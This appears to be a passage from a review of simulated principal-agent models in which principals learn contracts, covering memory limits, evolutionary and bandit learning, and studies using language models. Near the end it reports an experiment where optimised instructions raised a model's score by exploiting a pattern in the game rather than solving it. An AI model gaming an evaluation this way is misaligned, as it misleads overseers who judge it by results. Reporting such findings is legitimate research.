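In the calmest setting, giving up about 5 per cent of effort makes the target almost certain to be met. In the most turbulent setting, a target more than a fifth below the benchmark is still missed in 22 per cent of periods.

A longer memory helps because it steadies the forecast. In the most turbulent setting, a forecast based on one period typically changes by about 88 from one period to the next, and one based on three periods changes by about 29. With full memory, one more observation at the end of the run changes the forecast by about 3. The principal can then keep a target close to the limit, which is why effort reaches 0.9 of the benchmark.

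In this model, luck in one period is independent of luck in the next, so a principal who reacts to the last period is reacting to noise. She would do better to ignore it, but she doesn't know that its average is zero. Real conditions such as demand or prices often persist, and a short memory would then do less harm. Leitner and Wall do not test this.

### Does a wider local search protect the target?

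Leitner and Wall argue that a principal with a wide local search is better protected because she tends to stop further from the limit. They call this distance the stability margin.

Once the limit is less than half a band above her old target, every better target is inside the band. A global search covers only the rest of the range, so it can find only worse targets. She rejects them and keeps the old target until she next searches locally. With a forecast of zero, this starts at a target of about 1.82 if the band covers a tenth of the range, 1.73 if it covers a fifth and 1.60 if it covers a third. A forecast of 10 is enough to rule out 1.82, but it takes a forecast of 35 to rule out 1.60.

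The margin protects the principal, but she settles for less effort while it does so. The results suggest that the two effects roughly cancel out. In the first table, widening the local search from a tenth to a third changes final effort by at most 0.01 when memory is three periods or more. Leitner and Wall say in their discussion that the margin seems particularly useful in turbulent environments, but in their own results turbulence offsets its benefits.

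The band's width makes a clear difference only with one period of memory, especially in the calmest setting, where a wider band raises effort from 0.74 to 0.83. A simpler explanation is that, away from the limits, each local search raises her target by 5/24 of the band's width on average.

| Width of local search | Average rise per period, as a share of the benchmark | Periods needed to climb from half the benchmark to all of it |
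|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2.1% | 24 |
| A fifth | 4.2% | 12 |
| A third | 6.9% | 7 |

This agrees with the published speeds. Leitner and Wall measure the runs' distance from the benchmark as the sum of squared gaps. In the calmest setting with one period of memory, the sum takes 8 periods to fall to about 50 with the widest search and about 12 periods with the middle one. It falls very slowly with the narrowest search.

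The agreement also suggests that the principal always searches locally when she remembers only one period, unless her old target has become impossible. If she searched globally every time, the best of two new targets and the old one would average about 0.75 of the benchmark by period 2, but with the narrowest search she needs 20 periods to reach 0.74. In this case, a wide search helps because she climbs in bigger steps.

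A principal may still find the stability margin useful if she chooses it on purpose. Leitner and Wall suggest that she could look for a contract that is good enough and likely to last, instead of always trying for the best one. The table of targets above shows why this would work well in calm conditions and less well in turbulent ones.

### Excess effort

When the forecast is negative, the principal can choose a target above the benchmark, and the agent will carry it out. Leitner and Wall call this excess effort. They find that it grows as luck varies more and as memory gets shorter. The principal's tendency to search globally has no significant effect on its size.

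The next table compares the published results for one period of memory with the equation for the highest possible effort. The last column shows how far that limit is above the benchmark, on average, across all the negative forecasts.

| Standard deviation of luck | Share of periods with excess effort | Average excess in those periods | Average distance of the limit above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
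| 4.8 | 1–5% | 1.0–1.5% | 2% |
| 24 | 3–8% | 7–10% | 11% |
| 43 | 11–14% | 19–22% | 20% |
| 62 | 19–22% | 29–32% | 31% |

The equation gives the right size in every setting, but this is partly luck. The principal's target is usually below the limit, which should make the published figures lower. But Leitner and Wall count only the periods with excess effort. This leaves out many periods with mildly negative forecasts and makes the figures higher.

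The equation also allows effort above the benchmark whenever the forecast is negative, which is half the time, but the simulated agent exceeds the benchmark much less often. In the calmer settings, the principal has usually not climbed high enough to take advantage of a negative forecast. A longer memory in calm conditions makes excess effort more frequent, because the principal spends more time near the limit, but smaller, because the limit moves less.

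In the most turbulent setting, when the forecast falls below about −53, even the lowest target the principal can set is above the benchmark. That happens in about 20 per cent of periods, close to the published 19 to 22 per cent. Milder negative forecasts should add some more, so the calculation probably overstates the frequency slightly.

Leitner and Wall conclude that the principal can use incentives to control how likely excess effort is, but not how large it is. The evidence that she can control its likelihood comes mainly from the less turbulent settings. With a standard deviation of 24 and one period of memory, excess effort is about twice as frequent under the widest search as under the narrowest. In the most turbulent setting, the choice of search has little effect on the frequency.

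The second half is true only because the simulated principal always takes the highest target she finds. The agent does what the principal planned, so in many periods she could reduce the excess by choosing a lower target.

The principal also has little reason to prevent excessive effort. Suppose both parties expect luck of −40 and she chooses the highest possible target, 2.36, with a share of 2.6 per cent. If luck is actually zero, the outcome is 118 and she keeps about 115, compared with 94 at the benchmark. Had the agent known, he would have chosen an effort of about 1.90 under the same share, so the effort is excessive only from his point of view. The benchmark is the best she can do when both parties forecast correctly, and she gains when both are too pessimistic.

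Leitner and Wall warn that a manager could mistake such extra work for a return of kindness, although the simulated agent is selfish. To test this explanation, an employer would have to know what her employees expected, which is harder to observe than what they produced.

### Why turbulence helps at first

In Leitner and Wall's 2019 study, with one period of memory, effort in the most turbulent setting jumps to about 0.7 of the benchmark in period 2 and stays there. Effort in the calmest setting starts lower and climbs, overtaking the turbulent setting only after 10 periods if the local search is narrow, and after 4 if it is wide. Leitner and Wall call this result counterintuitive.

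They suggest that turbulent environments pressure the principal to innovate, and cite research in which companies facing turbulence with poor information become more innovative. The model partly supports this, because turbulence often makes the old target impossible and forces the principal to search globally. But it doesn't make her more inventive, since in every search she draws two new targets at random, whatever the environment.

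The moving limits explain more. After a forecast of −50, the possible targets run from about 1.84 to 2.48, so even the worst of them is 96 per cent of the benchmark. Most first targets are below this range, so the principal has to move up however little she searches. After a forecast of 50, the range runs from 0 to 1.48. Some of her old targets are too high, but most remain possible, so she loses less from good luck than she gains from bad luck. Over all forecasts, effort in period 2 averages roughly three-quarters of the benchmark, slightly more than the reported 0.68 to 0.71.

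In the least turbulent setting the limits hardly move, so the principal can raise effort only in small steps. At the speeds in the table above, effort rises from 0.5 to 0.7 of the benchmark by about period 10 with the narrowest search and period 4 with the widest, which is when the published curves cross. The mechanical explanation is stronger than the innovation explanation because it predicts both the size of the early lead and how long it lasts.

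This also affects Leitner and Wall's (2019) advice that organisations build a good information system about their environment before they look for new ways to carry out a task. In the simulation, memory matters more than search in nearly every setting. But neither costs anything, and a better view of the possible targets only changes the size of the range from which the principal draws two numbers. A company whose managers could compare many ways of doing a job at once might gain much more from searching.

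### If luck multiplied effort

The Sisyphus effect and excess effort both depend on the assumption that luck is added to the outcome. A unit of effort brings in 50 whether conditions are good or bad, so a pessimistic agent loses income but his work is just as productive.

In many jobs, luck changes what effort is worth. A salesperson's extra call brings in less when few customers want to buy, and in Holmström's repairman example luck multiplies effort. Suppose that the outcome in the simulation were effort times luck, with a positive forecast θ̂, and that everything else stayed the same. The agent's expected pay w would be φaθ̂, and the condition for his best effort would become

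w e^(−0.5w) = 0.2a².

The forecast now enters the condition only through w, which the principal can set by changing the share. The left side is still highest when w is 2, so the highest effort she can induce is 1.92 for every forecast, provided the required share is at most 1. With a reservation utility of zero, there is no positive lower limit on effort either. The range of targets would stay fixed, she would never have to start again because of good luck, and no forecast would allow a target above the benchmark.

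A fixed payment would have a similar effect even if luck still added to the outcome. If both parties expected the outcome to be 20 higher than before, the principal could lower the fixed payment by the agent's share of that 20, leaving the agent's expected pay and incentive to work unchanged.

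## Who bears the cost of limited memory

In a 2020 conference paper, Leitner and Wall gave the principal and the agent equally long memories, measured how hard the agent worked, and found that performance drops as the environment becomes more turbulent. In later studies with Patrick Reinwald, they simulated cases where one party can remember more than the other and recorded what each earns. In these simulations, the agent bears nearly all of the cost of limited memory.

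### Two memories instead of one

These models keep Leitner and Wall's proportional rule and utility from pay, but a unit of effort adds 1 to the outcome instead of 50, and the disutility of effort is a²/2. Each period, the principal compares her old target with two drawn at random from the whole range, so she does not choose between local and global search.

*Effects of limited and heterogeneous memory* gives each party a memory of three periods or of all periods. With three levels of variation in luck, this makes 12 scenarios, each simulated 700 times over 20 periods. Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2021), in *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation*, add memories of one and five periods, which makes 48 scenarios. The standard deviation of luck is 5, 25 or 45 per cent of the benchmark outcome.

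*Effects of limited and heterogeneous memory in hidden-action situations* (2021) and the larger study agree on the main results. The agent's utility falls when the environment is more turbulent and when the principal's memory is shorter. The agent's own memory has no significant effect, and the principal's utility stays about the same throughout. In the larger study, the agent loses about 20 per cent of his benchmark utility in the best case and about 60 per cent in the worst.

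Reinwald and colleagues measure the effect of a longer memory as the distance between two 20-period series of the agent's utility. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Dividing it by the square root of 20 gives the typical gap in a single period, shown here in percentage points of the agent's benchmark utility.

| Environment | Principal's memory rises from 1 to 5, agent's is 1 | Principal's memory rises from 1 to 5, agent's is 5 | Agent's memory rises from 1 to 5, principal's is 1 | Agent's memory rises from 1 to 5, principal's is 5 |
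|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 8.8 | 8.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Moderately turbulent | 11.5 | 10.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Turbulent | 9.9 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

All the gaps in the first two columns of figures are statistically significant, and none of the others are. Even the gap of 4.2 is not evidence of a hidden effect, because with 700 runs, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points between two identical scenarios in the turbulent setting.

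The journal version is Reinwald, Leitner and Wall's *Performance-based pay and limited information access* (2024). Neugart and Westerhoff (2024) summarise its findings similarly in *Special Issue on "Advancing Agent-Based Economics"*, but they write that the optimal sharing rule does not always emerge, whereas the 2021 abstract states that it does not emerge. The article's published source code and datasets cover 200 periods for pairs with unlimited memory, which is long enough to show whether the agent's loss fades.

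### Why a lower share hurts him more than her

At the benchmark share of about 45 per cent, the principal earns 0.226 and the agent's utility is 0.092. The next table, derived from the model's functions, shows what happens if the share is lower and luck is at its average of zero.

| Share φ | Agent's effort | Principal's profit, % of benchmark | Agent's utility, % of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
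| 45% | 0.41 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 0.37 | 99 | 80 |
| 35% | 0.33 | 95 | 63 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 89 | 47 |

The benchmark share maximises the principal's profit. Small changes around it barely reduce that profit, because the pay she saves roughly offsets the output she loses. The agent is far from his own maximum, since he would prefer a larger share at every level in the table. The percentages slightly exaggerate the difference because he starts with less, but he also loses more in absolute terms, bearing about three-quarters of the combined loss at a share of 35 per cent.

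This accounts for only part of the result. A constant share of 28 per cent would reduce the agent's utility by about 60 per cent, but it would also reduce the principal's profit by 14 per cent, and Reinwald and colleagues find her close to the optimum in every scenario. Some of her loss may go undetected in the turbulent setting, where luck makes each period's average profit uncertain by about 5 per cent either way. The rest of the explanation is that the share changes with her forecast.

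Suppose the principal remembers one period and last period's luck was 0.185, one standard deviation in the turbulent setting. If she expects the same again, the share she pays the agent, φ, applies to a windfall as well as to the agent's output. A large φ therefore looks expensive, and she would ideally cut it to 35.5 per cent. After equally bad luck, she would ideally raise it to 55.5 per cent. These errors would roughly cancel for the agent, but the principal in the 2020 model never looks for targets above the benchmark effort, so she cannot make the second adjustment. The table assumes that both parties make the same forecast and that luck then turns out to be zero.

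| Forecast of luck | Share | Effort | Principal's profit, % of benchmark | Agent's utility, % of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.185 | 35.5% | 0.32 | 93 | 64 |
| −0.185, no limit on the target | 55.5% | 0.51 | 100 | 145 |
| −0.185, target limited to the benchmark | 43% | 0.41 | 103 | 92 |

With the limit, the agent averages 78 per cent of his benchmark utility across the good and bad forecasts, and the principal averages 98 per cent. Without it, he would average 105 per cent and she would average about 96. The falling premiums in the later studies suggest that they have the same limit. If they do, it is probably a large part of the reason why the agent bears the loss from the principal's errors. He gains when she has a longer memory, because it keeps her forecast near zero and her share near 45 per cent.

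### Why his own memory hardly matters

With these functions, the agent's condition for his best effort is

φe^(−0.5φ(a + θ̂)) = a,

where θ̂ is his forecast. If the share is 45 per cent and he wrongly expects luck of 0.185, his effort falls only from 0.410 to 0.395. He was at his best effort, so this small mistake costs him about 0.1 per cent of his utility.

The principal is hardly affected either. His effort is 0.015 below her target, so her record of luck is wrong by 0.015, while luck typically varies by 0.185. Letting the memories differ gives the agent private information, which he lacked in Leitner and Wall's studies, but it is worth almost nothing with these functions. A model in which luck changed the productivity of effort would be a better test, because the agent could then use a good forecast to decide when to work hard.

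### Is the principal opportunistic?

Reinwald and colleagues suggest that the principal withholds a risk premium from the agent and protects her own utility at his expense. They say her behaviour might be interpreted as opportunism, which Oliver Williamson defined as "self-interest-seeking with guile", though they add that it may be unintentional.

Both the simulated principal and Holmström's are self-interested, but Holmström's leaves the agent with less. In Holmström's model the participation constraint binds unless a lower limit on pay prevents it. When it binds, an agent with a reservation utility of zero gets exactly zero, so he has no surplus to lose. The simulated agent has a benchmark utility of 0.092 only because his pay has no fixed part that the principal could reduce. He loses part of this surplus, but on average he still does better than his reservation utility.

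The risk premium is also too small to explain the result. In the turbulent setting with a share of 45 per cent, variation in pay lowers the agent's average utility by less than 2 per cent, while the losses to be explained are 20 to 60 per cent. A falling share alone does not contradict the theory, because the share also falls in the best linear contract as luck matters more. But in that contract the fixed part of the pay rises to compensate the agent for the risk he still bears, whereas the simulated principal can adjust only the share.

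The principal in the program isn't trying to deceive the agent either. She doesn't know that luck averages zero, and she offers the contract she expects to be best for her. Her errors would look like exploitation only to someone who knew the benchmark.

Reinwald and colleagues argue that the principal has no reason to pay for a better memory, since it would hardly change her profit, although the agent would gain a lot from it. They also argue that he would not help her by disclosing what he knows about the environment, because she could then work out his effort and pay him for it directly. That would be a good reason to hide this period's θ, but the principal's problem is that she forgets her past estimates, which were nearly right when she made them. The agent could remind her of those without revealing much about his effort that she does not already assume.

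### A fixed wage, a better alternative and the right to leave

If the contract includes a fixed payment, a principal who expects luck of zero does best to sell the agent the whole project, because the simulated agent ignores risk. She charges him 0.452 and lets him keep the outcome. His effort doubles to 0.83 and he is left with his reservation utility of zero, while her profit doubles from 0.226 to 0.452.

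The principal's forecast now goes into the price. If she expects good luck of 0.1, she charges 0.552, and an agent who expects less luck will refuse. If she remembers one period and he remembers them all, her forecast will exceed his about half the time, so she would lose about half of her contracts unless she lowered the price. Her short memory would then cost her a great deal, and she would have a reason to improve it.

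A higher reservation utility would also protect the agent. Reinwald and colleagues set it to zero and call this a normalisation without loss of generality. But in their functions, an agent with no pay and no work gets zero, and a share of the outcome usually gives him more. If he could get a utility of 0.08 elsewhere, he would refuse any share below about 42 per cent when he expects average luck. His utility could then fall by at most 13 per cent, and the principal would bear the rest of the loss through higher pay or rejected offers.

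Refusals could matter even with a reservation utility of zero. In the turbulent setting, an agent who remembers only one period would expect to lose from the benchmark contract whenever last period's luck was below about −0.22, which happens in 12 per cent of periods. Reinwald and colleagues ensure that he always accepts. They warn that real employees might come to feel exploited and look for other jobs, but the simulated agent cannot leave, so the model gives no estimate of the principal's loss from such departures.

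### Memory in the contract

The principal in these studies uses her memory to forecast luck, but economists who study repeated moral hazard use "memory" to mean that a contract makes today's pay depend on past outcomes. Rogerson's *Repeated Moral Hazard* (1985) showed that the best long-term contract generally has this feature, even if the periods are otherwise unrelated and the principal knows all the probabilities from the start.

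The project worth 100 shows why. Suppose the agent does it twice, with the same probabilities, the same disutility of effort and a reservation utility of 4 each time, and cannot save or borrow. Repeating the one-period contract of 49 after success and 4 after failure costs the principal 40 each time, or 80 in all. The best two-period contract costs her 78:

| | First project succeeds | First project fails |
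|---|---|---|
| Pay for the first project | 42.25 | 16 |
| Pay for the second if it succeeds | 56.25 | 25 |
| Pay for the second if it fails | 6.25 | 0 |

To make the agent work on the first project, success must still be worth 5 more units of utility to him than failure. The principal provides half of this at once and half through better terms on the second project. Because each increase in pay adds less to his utility than the last, two moderate rewards cost her less than one large one. The two projects would cost her 72 if she could see his effort. Memory in the contract removes a quarter of the agency cost, which is the amount she pays above 72.

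Rogerson's condition is that 1/U′ today must equal the expected value of 1/U′ tomorrow. With square-root utility, 1/U′ is twice the square root of pay. After a first success, 1/U′ is 13 today, and tomorrow it is 15 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2, for an expected value of 13.

This contract works only if the agent can commit to stay. After a failure, his expected utility from the second project is only 2, and he could get 4 elsewhere. If he is free to leave, the principal has to offer him at least 4 for the second project whatever happened in the first. She can still improve his terms after a success, but the two projects now cost her 79.6, which removes most of the saving. *Contrats de travail répétés* (Chiappori and Macho-Stadler, 1990) studies workers who cannot commit to stay and who also build up skills on the job. Whether the best contract has memory then depends on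 the parameters, and it has none if the reservation utility is high enough.

Saving complicates the problem further, because after a first success the agent in the example would like to put aside some of his 42.25 in case the second project fails, and those savings would weaken his incentive to work on it. Chiappori et al. (1994), in *Repeated Moral Hazard*, therefore consider access to credit along with memory and commitment. In a two-period laboratory test, *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory* found that principals can benefit from long-term contracts that depend on the past, as the theory predicts.

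The simulated contracts contain no such promises. Past outcomes affect the agent's next share only by changing the principal's forecast. In the models with separate memories, a good outcome leads the principal to expect good luck and offer the agent a lower share, the opposite of what happens under Rogerson's contract. A far-sighted agent would therefore hold back a little effort, which economists call the ratchet effect. In Leitner and Wall's version, he would instead gain from working slightly harder.

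## Other simulations of principals and agents who learn

In the simulations by Leitner, Wall and Reinwald, the principal knows the agent's preferences and how effort produces the outcome, so she can predict his response to any share she offers. In Vetschera's *Experimentation and Learning in Repeated Cooperation*, the principal knows the agent's preferences only incompletely and adjusts the incentives as she learns about them. Vetschera compared several learning strategies against different types of agent and concluded that it matters whether the principal specifies the agent's preferences correctly.

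Other researchers go further and let the principal find out from results alone which contracts pay.

### Learning alone and learning from others

Some simulations model learning as evolution. A computer keeps a population of strategies, copies the successful ones more often, and occasionally changes one at random. Rose and Willemain (1996) applied this method to hidden action in *The principal-agent problem with evolutionary learning*. Jasmina Arifovic and Alexander Karaivanov later used it to ask whether a principal does better by learning from her own trials or from other principals.

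In *Evolutionary Learning in a Principal-Agent Model* (Arifovic and Karaivanov, 2006), the principal owns an asset such as a piece of land, and the agent supplies effort. They share an uncertain output and sign a new one-period contract each time. The principal sees the output but not the effort, and she doesn't know the agent's preferences or the technology. The benchmark is the best contract for a fully rational principal. *Learning by Doing vs. Learning from Others in a Principal-Agent Model* (Arifovic and Karaivanov, 2007) compares four learning rules.

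| Learning rule | How the principal picks her next contract |
|---|---|
| Social evolutionary learning | She copies principals who earned more and occasionally tries something new |
| Reinforcement learning | She repeats contracts that have paid off for her |
| Experience-weighted attraction | She also gives weight to what other contracts would have earned |
| Individual evolutionary learning | She keeps her own set of contracts, multiplies those with high actual or estimated profits, and adds new ones |

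Only social learning did well at finding the optimal contract. Arifovic and Karaivanov (2010) reached the same conclusion in the journal version. They give three reasons why learning is so hard here, and the project worth 100 illustrates each.

The first is luck. The best contract for inducing hard work pays the agent 49 after success and 4 after failure. It earns the principal 40 on average, but on any one project she makes either 51 or −4. A slightly more generous contract that pays 50.4 and 4.4 earns her 38.8 on average. She would need to try each contract about 2,600 times before the difference in average profit was twice its standard error.

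The second is a cliff in the principal's payoff at the best contract, which gives the agent exactly his reservation utility. If the principal pays slightly more, she loses a little. If she pays slightly less, the agent refuses and she earns nothing, which will happen often if she experiments around the best contract.

The third reason applies to the two rules that estimate what untried contracts would have earned. Principals who use these rules assume that the agent would have done the same thing under a different contract. Suppose the principal is paying 49 and 4 and the agent is working hard. She considers a flat wage of 36, assumes that he would still work hard, and expects a profit of 44 instead of 40. When she switches, he slacks and she earns 4. Now she assumes that he will slack under every contract. She expects to earn 24 from a flat wage of 16 but only 18 from the old contract, which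 would pay him an average of 22 for an average output of 40. She settles on the flat wage of 16 and has no reason to go back.

Copying avoids this mistake because it uses only profits that some principal has earned. When Arifovic and Karaivanov restricted individual evolutionary learning to realised profits too, it did better than the other individual rules but worse than social learning. A single principal has to do all the experimenting herself, whereas a population tries many contracts at once.

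Arifovic and Karaivanov note that in experiments with people, learning rules that include imagined payoffs usually predict behaviour better than rules that ignore them. They offer two explanations for the failure. The learning rules may describe people badly, or the theory of optimal contracts may require more than people can do. The Cologne experiment favours the first explanation, because most of its outcome-based contracts gave the agent enough reason to work hard. The principals who offered those contracts seem to have understood that the agent would respond to them.

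Evolutionary search itself can find the right contract if it scores the candidates correctly. Curiel-Cabral, Di Giannatale and Labrador-Badía (2022), in *Risk Aversion, Reservation Utility and Bargaining Power*, used an evolutionary algorithm to solve a one-period contract problem, and its answers matched their analytic solutions. Nobody in their model learns. The algorithm is given the utility functions and the probabilities, and uses evolution only to calculate the contract.

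Two other studies use social or evolutionary learning to explain contracts that look odd in theory. Stole's point about commitment implies that both parties could gain by renegotiating an incentive contract once the work is done, yet real incentive contracts last. Squintani (2003), in *Moral hazard, renegotiation, and forgetfulness*, models people who learn from one another and finds that simple incentive contracts can nevertheless persist.

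Badawi's *Loopholes in Complex Contracts* starts from a 2016 case in which the clothing company J. Crew used a loophole in a debt contract to move 250 million dollars of collateral out of its lenders' reach. In Badawi's simulation, new contracts combine terms from older ones according to how well those performed. Over time the parties learn to allow the agent more activity, and loopholes appear as a by-product. A term can do well for years only because no agent has yet found a way around it.

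### Contracts as slot machines

Computer scientists have approached the same problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which each contract is like a slot machine with unknown odds. The principal has to divide her time between the contract that has paid best so far and others that might be better. Like Arifovic and Karaivanov's modified rule, a bandit algorithm learns from profits actually earned, and its designers can prove an upper limit on the profit lost while learning.

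They measure that cost as regret, the difference between what the principal would have earned by offering the best contract in every round and what she earned while learning.

*Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014) studies a requester on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. A new worker arrives each round, and the requester sees only the quality of his result, not his effort, his ability or how much he dislikes the work. She can pay between 0 and 1, where 1 is the value of the most valuable result, and can never pay less for a better result.

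Their algorithm starts with the whole range of contracts and divides the promising parts more and more finely. It can also rule out contracts that it has not tried. For example, the risk-neutral agent without savings works hard if the bonus for success is at least 50, slacks if it is between 40 and 50, and refuses anything lower. The principal does not know this, but if we ignore luck, she would learn the following from three trials.

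| Bonus | Average output | Average pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 45 | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| 60 | 80 | 48 | 32 |

A higher bonus never makes the agent work less. Any bonus between 40 and 45 must therefore bring in exactly 40 and cost the principal at least 16, so she cannot earn more than 24 from it. She already earns 32 from a bonus of 60, so she can rule out the range from 40 to 45. A bonus between 45 and 60 might earn her as much as 80 − 18 = 62, so she searches there next and eventually closes in on 50, which earns her 40. If the outcome also depends on luck, she has to repeat each trial until the average is reliable enough to justify dividing the range again.

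Ho and colleagues point out that this reasoning holds even if some workers are not rational, as long as raising the bonus for reaching a given quality makes workers, taken together, more likely to reach it. But the rule that pay never falls as results improve can exclude the best contract, as it would in Stole's case of three outcomes. Ho and colleagues also compare the algorithm only with a list of contracts chosen beforehand, such as all those in whole cents, and could not show in general how much better the best contract outside the list might be.

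Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, removed these restrictions and measured how much experience a principal needs to learn a good contract. For linear contracts, they proved that her regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. If the constant were 1, she would lose about 100 over 1,000 rounds and 400 over 8,000. Her average loss per round would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

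Learning a separate payment for every outcome is much harder. With m outcomes, Zhu and colleagues give a method whose regret grows no faster than about T^(1 − 1/(2m+1)), and they prove that in the worst case no method's regret can grow more slowly than T^(1 − 1/(m+2)). For each rate, the table shows how many times longer the principal must keep learning before her average loss halves.

| Number of outcomes | Least possible in the worst case | Enough with their method |
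|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 5 | 128 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 4,096 | About 2.1 million |

This is a reason to use simple contracts that doesn't depend on manipulation or unknown actions. Holmström's rule may be far better than a fixed share for a principal who knows the probabilities, but a principal who has to find the rule by trial and error might use bad contracts for most of her career.

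The cliffs cause trouble here too. In the example, lowering the bonus from 50 to 49 makes the agent slack and cuts the principal's profit from 40 to 20.4. Testing a fine grid of contracts doesn't solve this, because the best contract may be at an edge and the nearest one on the grid may be on the wrong side. Zhu and colleagues found a way to change a contract that never causes a cliff. The principal raises the payment for each outcome by, say, a tenth of what she would otherwise have kept, so the agent gets his old pay plus a tenth of her old profit. If this makes him choose a different action, that action was no better for him on the old terms, so it must bring her a higher profit on those terms. She keeps nine-tenths of that profit, so she loses at most a tenth of what she had. In the example, this raises the bonus from 50 to 55 and leaves her with a profit of 36. A principal who is unsure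 where the edge lies should therefore err towards paying too much.

The middle column is based on an extreme worst case, in which the number of actions open to the agent grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) shows that if all agents are alike and effort has diminishing returns, the number of rounds needed grows only as a power of the size of the problem, instead of exponentially. Assuming diminishing returns is restrictive, however, as it was in Rogerson's convexity condition.

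### Language models as the hidden technology

Companies now delegate work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task, and cannot always see how the work was done. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) applies the hidden-action model to this situation. The agent chooses between a cheap language model and a better, more expensive one, and decides how many tokens (the units of text that language models process) to use on the task. The principal sees only how accurate the answers are and pays the agent a share of their value.

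Sreenivas and Larson measured how the accuracy of small open models from three families rises with the number of tokens, on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy is zero for the first tokens, then rises at a diminishing rate towards a ceiling. From the fitted curves they calculated the share at which the agent should switch from the cheaper model to the better one. This share matters a great deal to the principal. The next table uses their formulas for one pair, the 1-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, when a token costs four times as much on the larger one.

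| Share paid to the agent | Model he uses | Tokens | Accuracy | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% (best share if he uses the small model) | Small | 509 | 43% | 37.2 |
| Just under 36.7% | Small | 695 | 47% | 30.0 |
| 36.7% | Large | 592 | 70% | 44.6 |

The best contract is again at the edge of a cliff. Because it has no fixed part, the agent earns about 14 after paying for his tokens, although he would accept zero.

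Sreenivas and Larson then replaced the rational agent with a bandit algorithm. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share, chose a model and a token budget, and answered 16 questions. In 10 of the 14 model pairings they report, theory predicts that the agent will switch models at a particular share, and the algorithm switched within about 16 per cent of that share in all 10. In the other four, one model should always be the better choice, and the algorithm always chose it. Next they fixed the agent's behaviour and let a second bandit algorithm play the principal for 3,000 rounds, choosing among 21 possible shares. In the pair above, the second algorithm settled close to the predicted contract.

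Effort is truly hidden in this study, because the principal cannot observe or contract on the agent's choice of model or token budget, both of which cost the agent money. But the learning was easier than the result suggests, because Sreenivas and Larson gave the agent's algorithm the mathematical form of its best payoff, which they had derived from the theory. A version without this help showed similar trends but took longer to learn. The principal and the agent also never learned at the same time. When Sreenivas and Larson had a stronger language model make the agent's decisions directly, its choice of model broadly matched the theory, but its token budget did not.

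### Language models as agents

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses language models as the decision makers. The study is based on Holmström's 1982 model of teams, where each member bears the whole cost of his effort but receives only part of what it produces. Each of two players chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other player can find out which one, and doing so requires paying k and giving up a safe reward of 0.35.

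In the most controlled version, Malenfant scripted the other player so that looking up the unsafe option always led to a team success worth 1 in total. A player who gets a share α of this should look it up only if α is more than 0.35 + k. If k is 0.10, for example, looking it up costs 0.45, so a player with a 40 per cent share loses by doing so, even though the team gains. Malenfant varied the share and the price over 3,015 decisions for each model. Three models switched their choice close to the predicted share.

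| Model | Average error in the switching share | Looked it up when this lost 0.05 | When it made no difference | When it gained 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Two other models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5, looked it up more than half the time at every price and share. Fable did so in 98 per cent of the cases where it lost by doing so, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Opus did so in 46 per cent of such cases but in only 15 per cent just below the boundary, so its small average error does not reflect how often it gave unprofitable help further away. In their written reasons, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other player's safety first. Like the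 Cologne students who worked hard for a flat wage after promising to, these models did not simply maximise their own payoff.

Malenfant's study tests the incentive constraint and little else from Holmström's model. Nobody designs the contract or bears risk. In the scripted version the action isn't really hidden either, because the team succeeds exactly when the player looks up the information, so anyone who sees the result can infer what the player did.

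A further experiment is closer to the problem of paying for outcomes. Malenfant used an automatic method that rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Muse's team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while the share of cases in which it looked up the information fell from 51 per cent to almost none. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the original game, where the option that looked most attractive was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when he reversed it. A principal who judged only by results would have preferred the new instructions until conditions changed.

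### What each approach assumes

| | What the principal has to learn | What she knows from the start | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leitner and Wall | Average luck and a good target | His preferences and how effort produces the outcome | The same throughout; learns about luck |
| Arifovic and Karaivanov | Which way of sharing output earns most | Neither his preferences nor the technology | Responds to each contract |
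| Ho and colleagues | Which set of bonuses earns most | The value of each outcome and the number of rounds | A new one each round, who chooses what is best for him |
| Zhu and colleagues | Which payments earn most | The value of each outcome | May differ each round; chooses what is best for him |
| Sreenivas and Larson | Which of 21 shares earns most | The value of accuracy | Learns first, then stays fixed |

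The bandit studies drop Leitner and Wall's assumption that the principal can predict the agent's response, but they also leave out risk aversion. The agents in the studies by Ho, Zhu, Sreenivas and their co-authors care only about average pay minus the cost of effort, and hidden effort is expensive because the principal cannot charge them for the job. The principal therefore does not have to weigh incentives against insurance, either in these models or in Leitner and Wall's simulation, where the agent also ignores risk.

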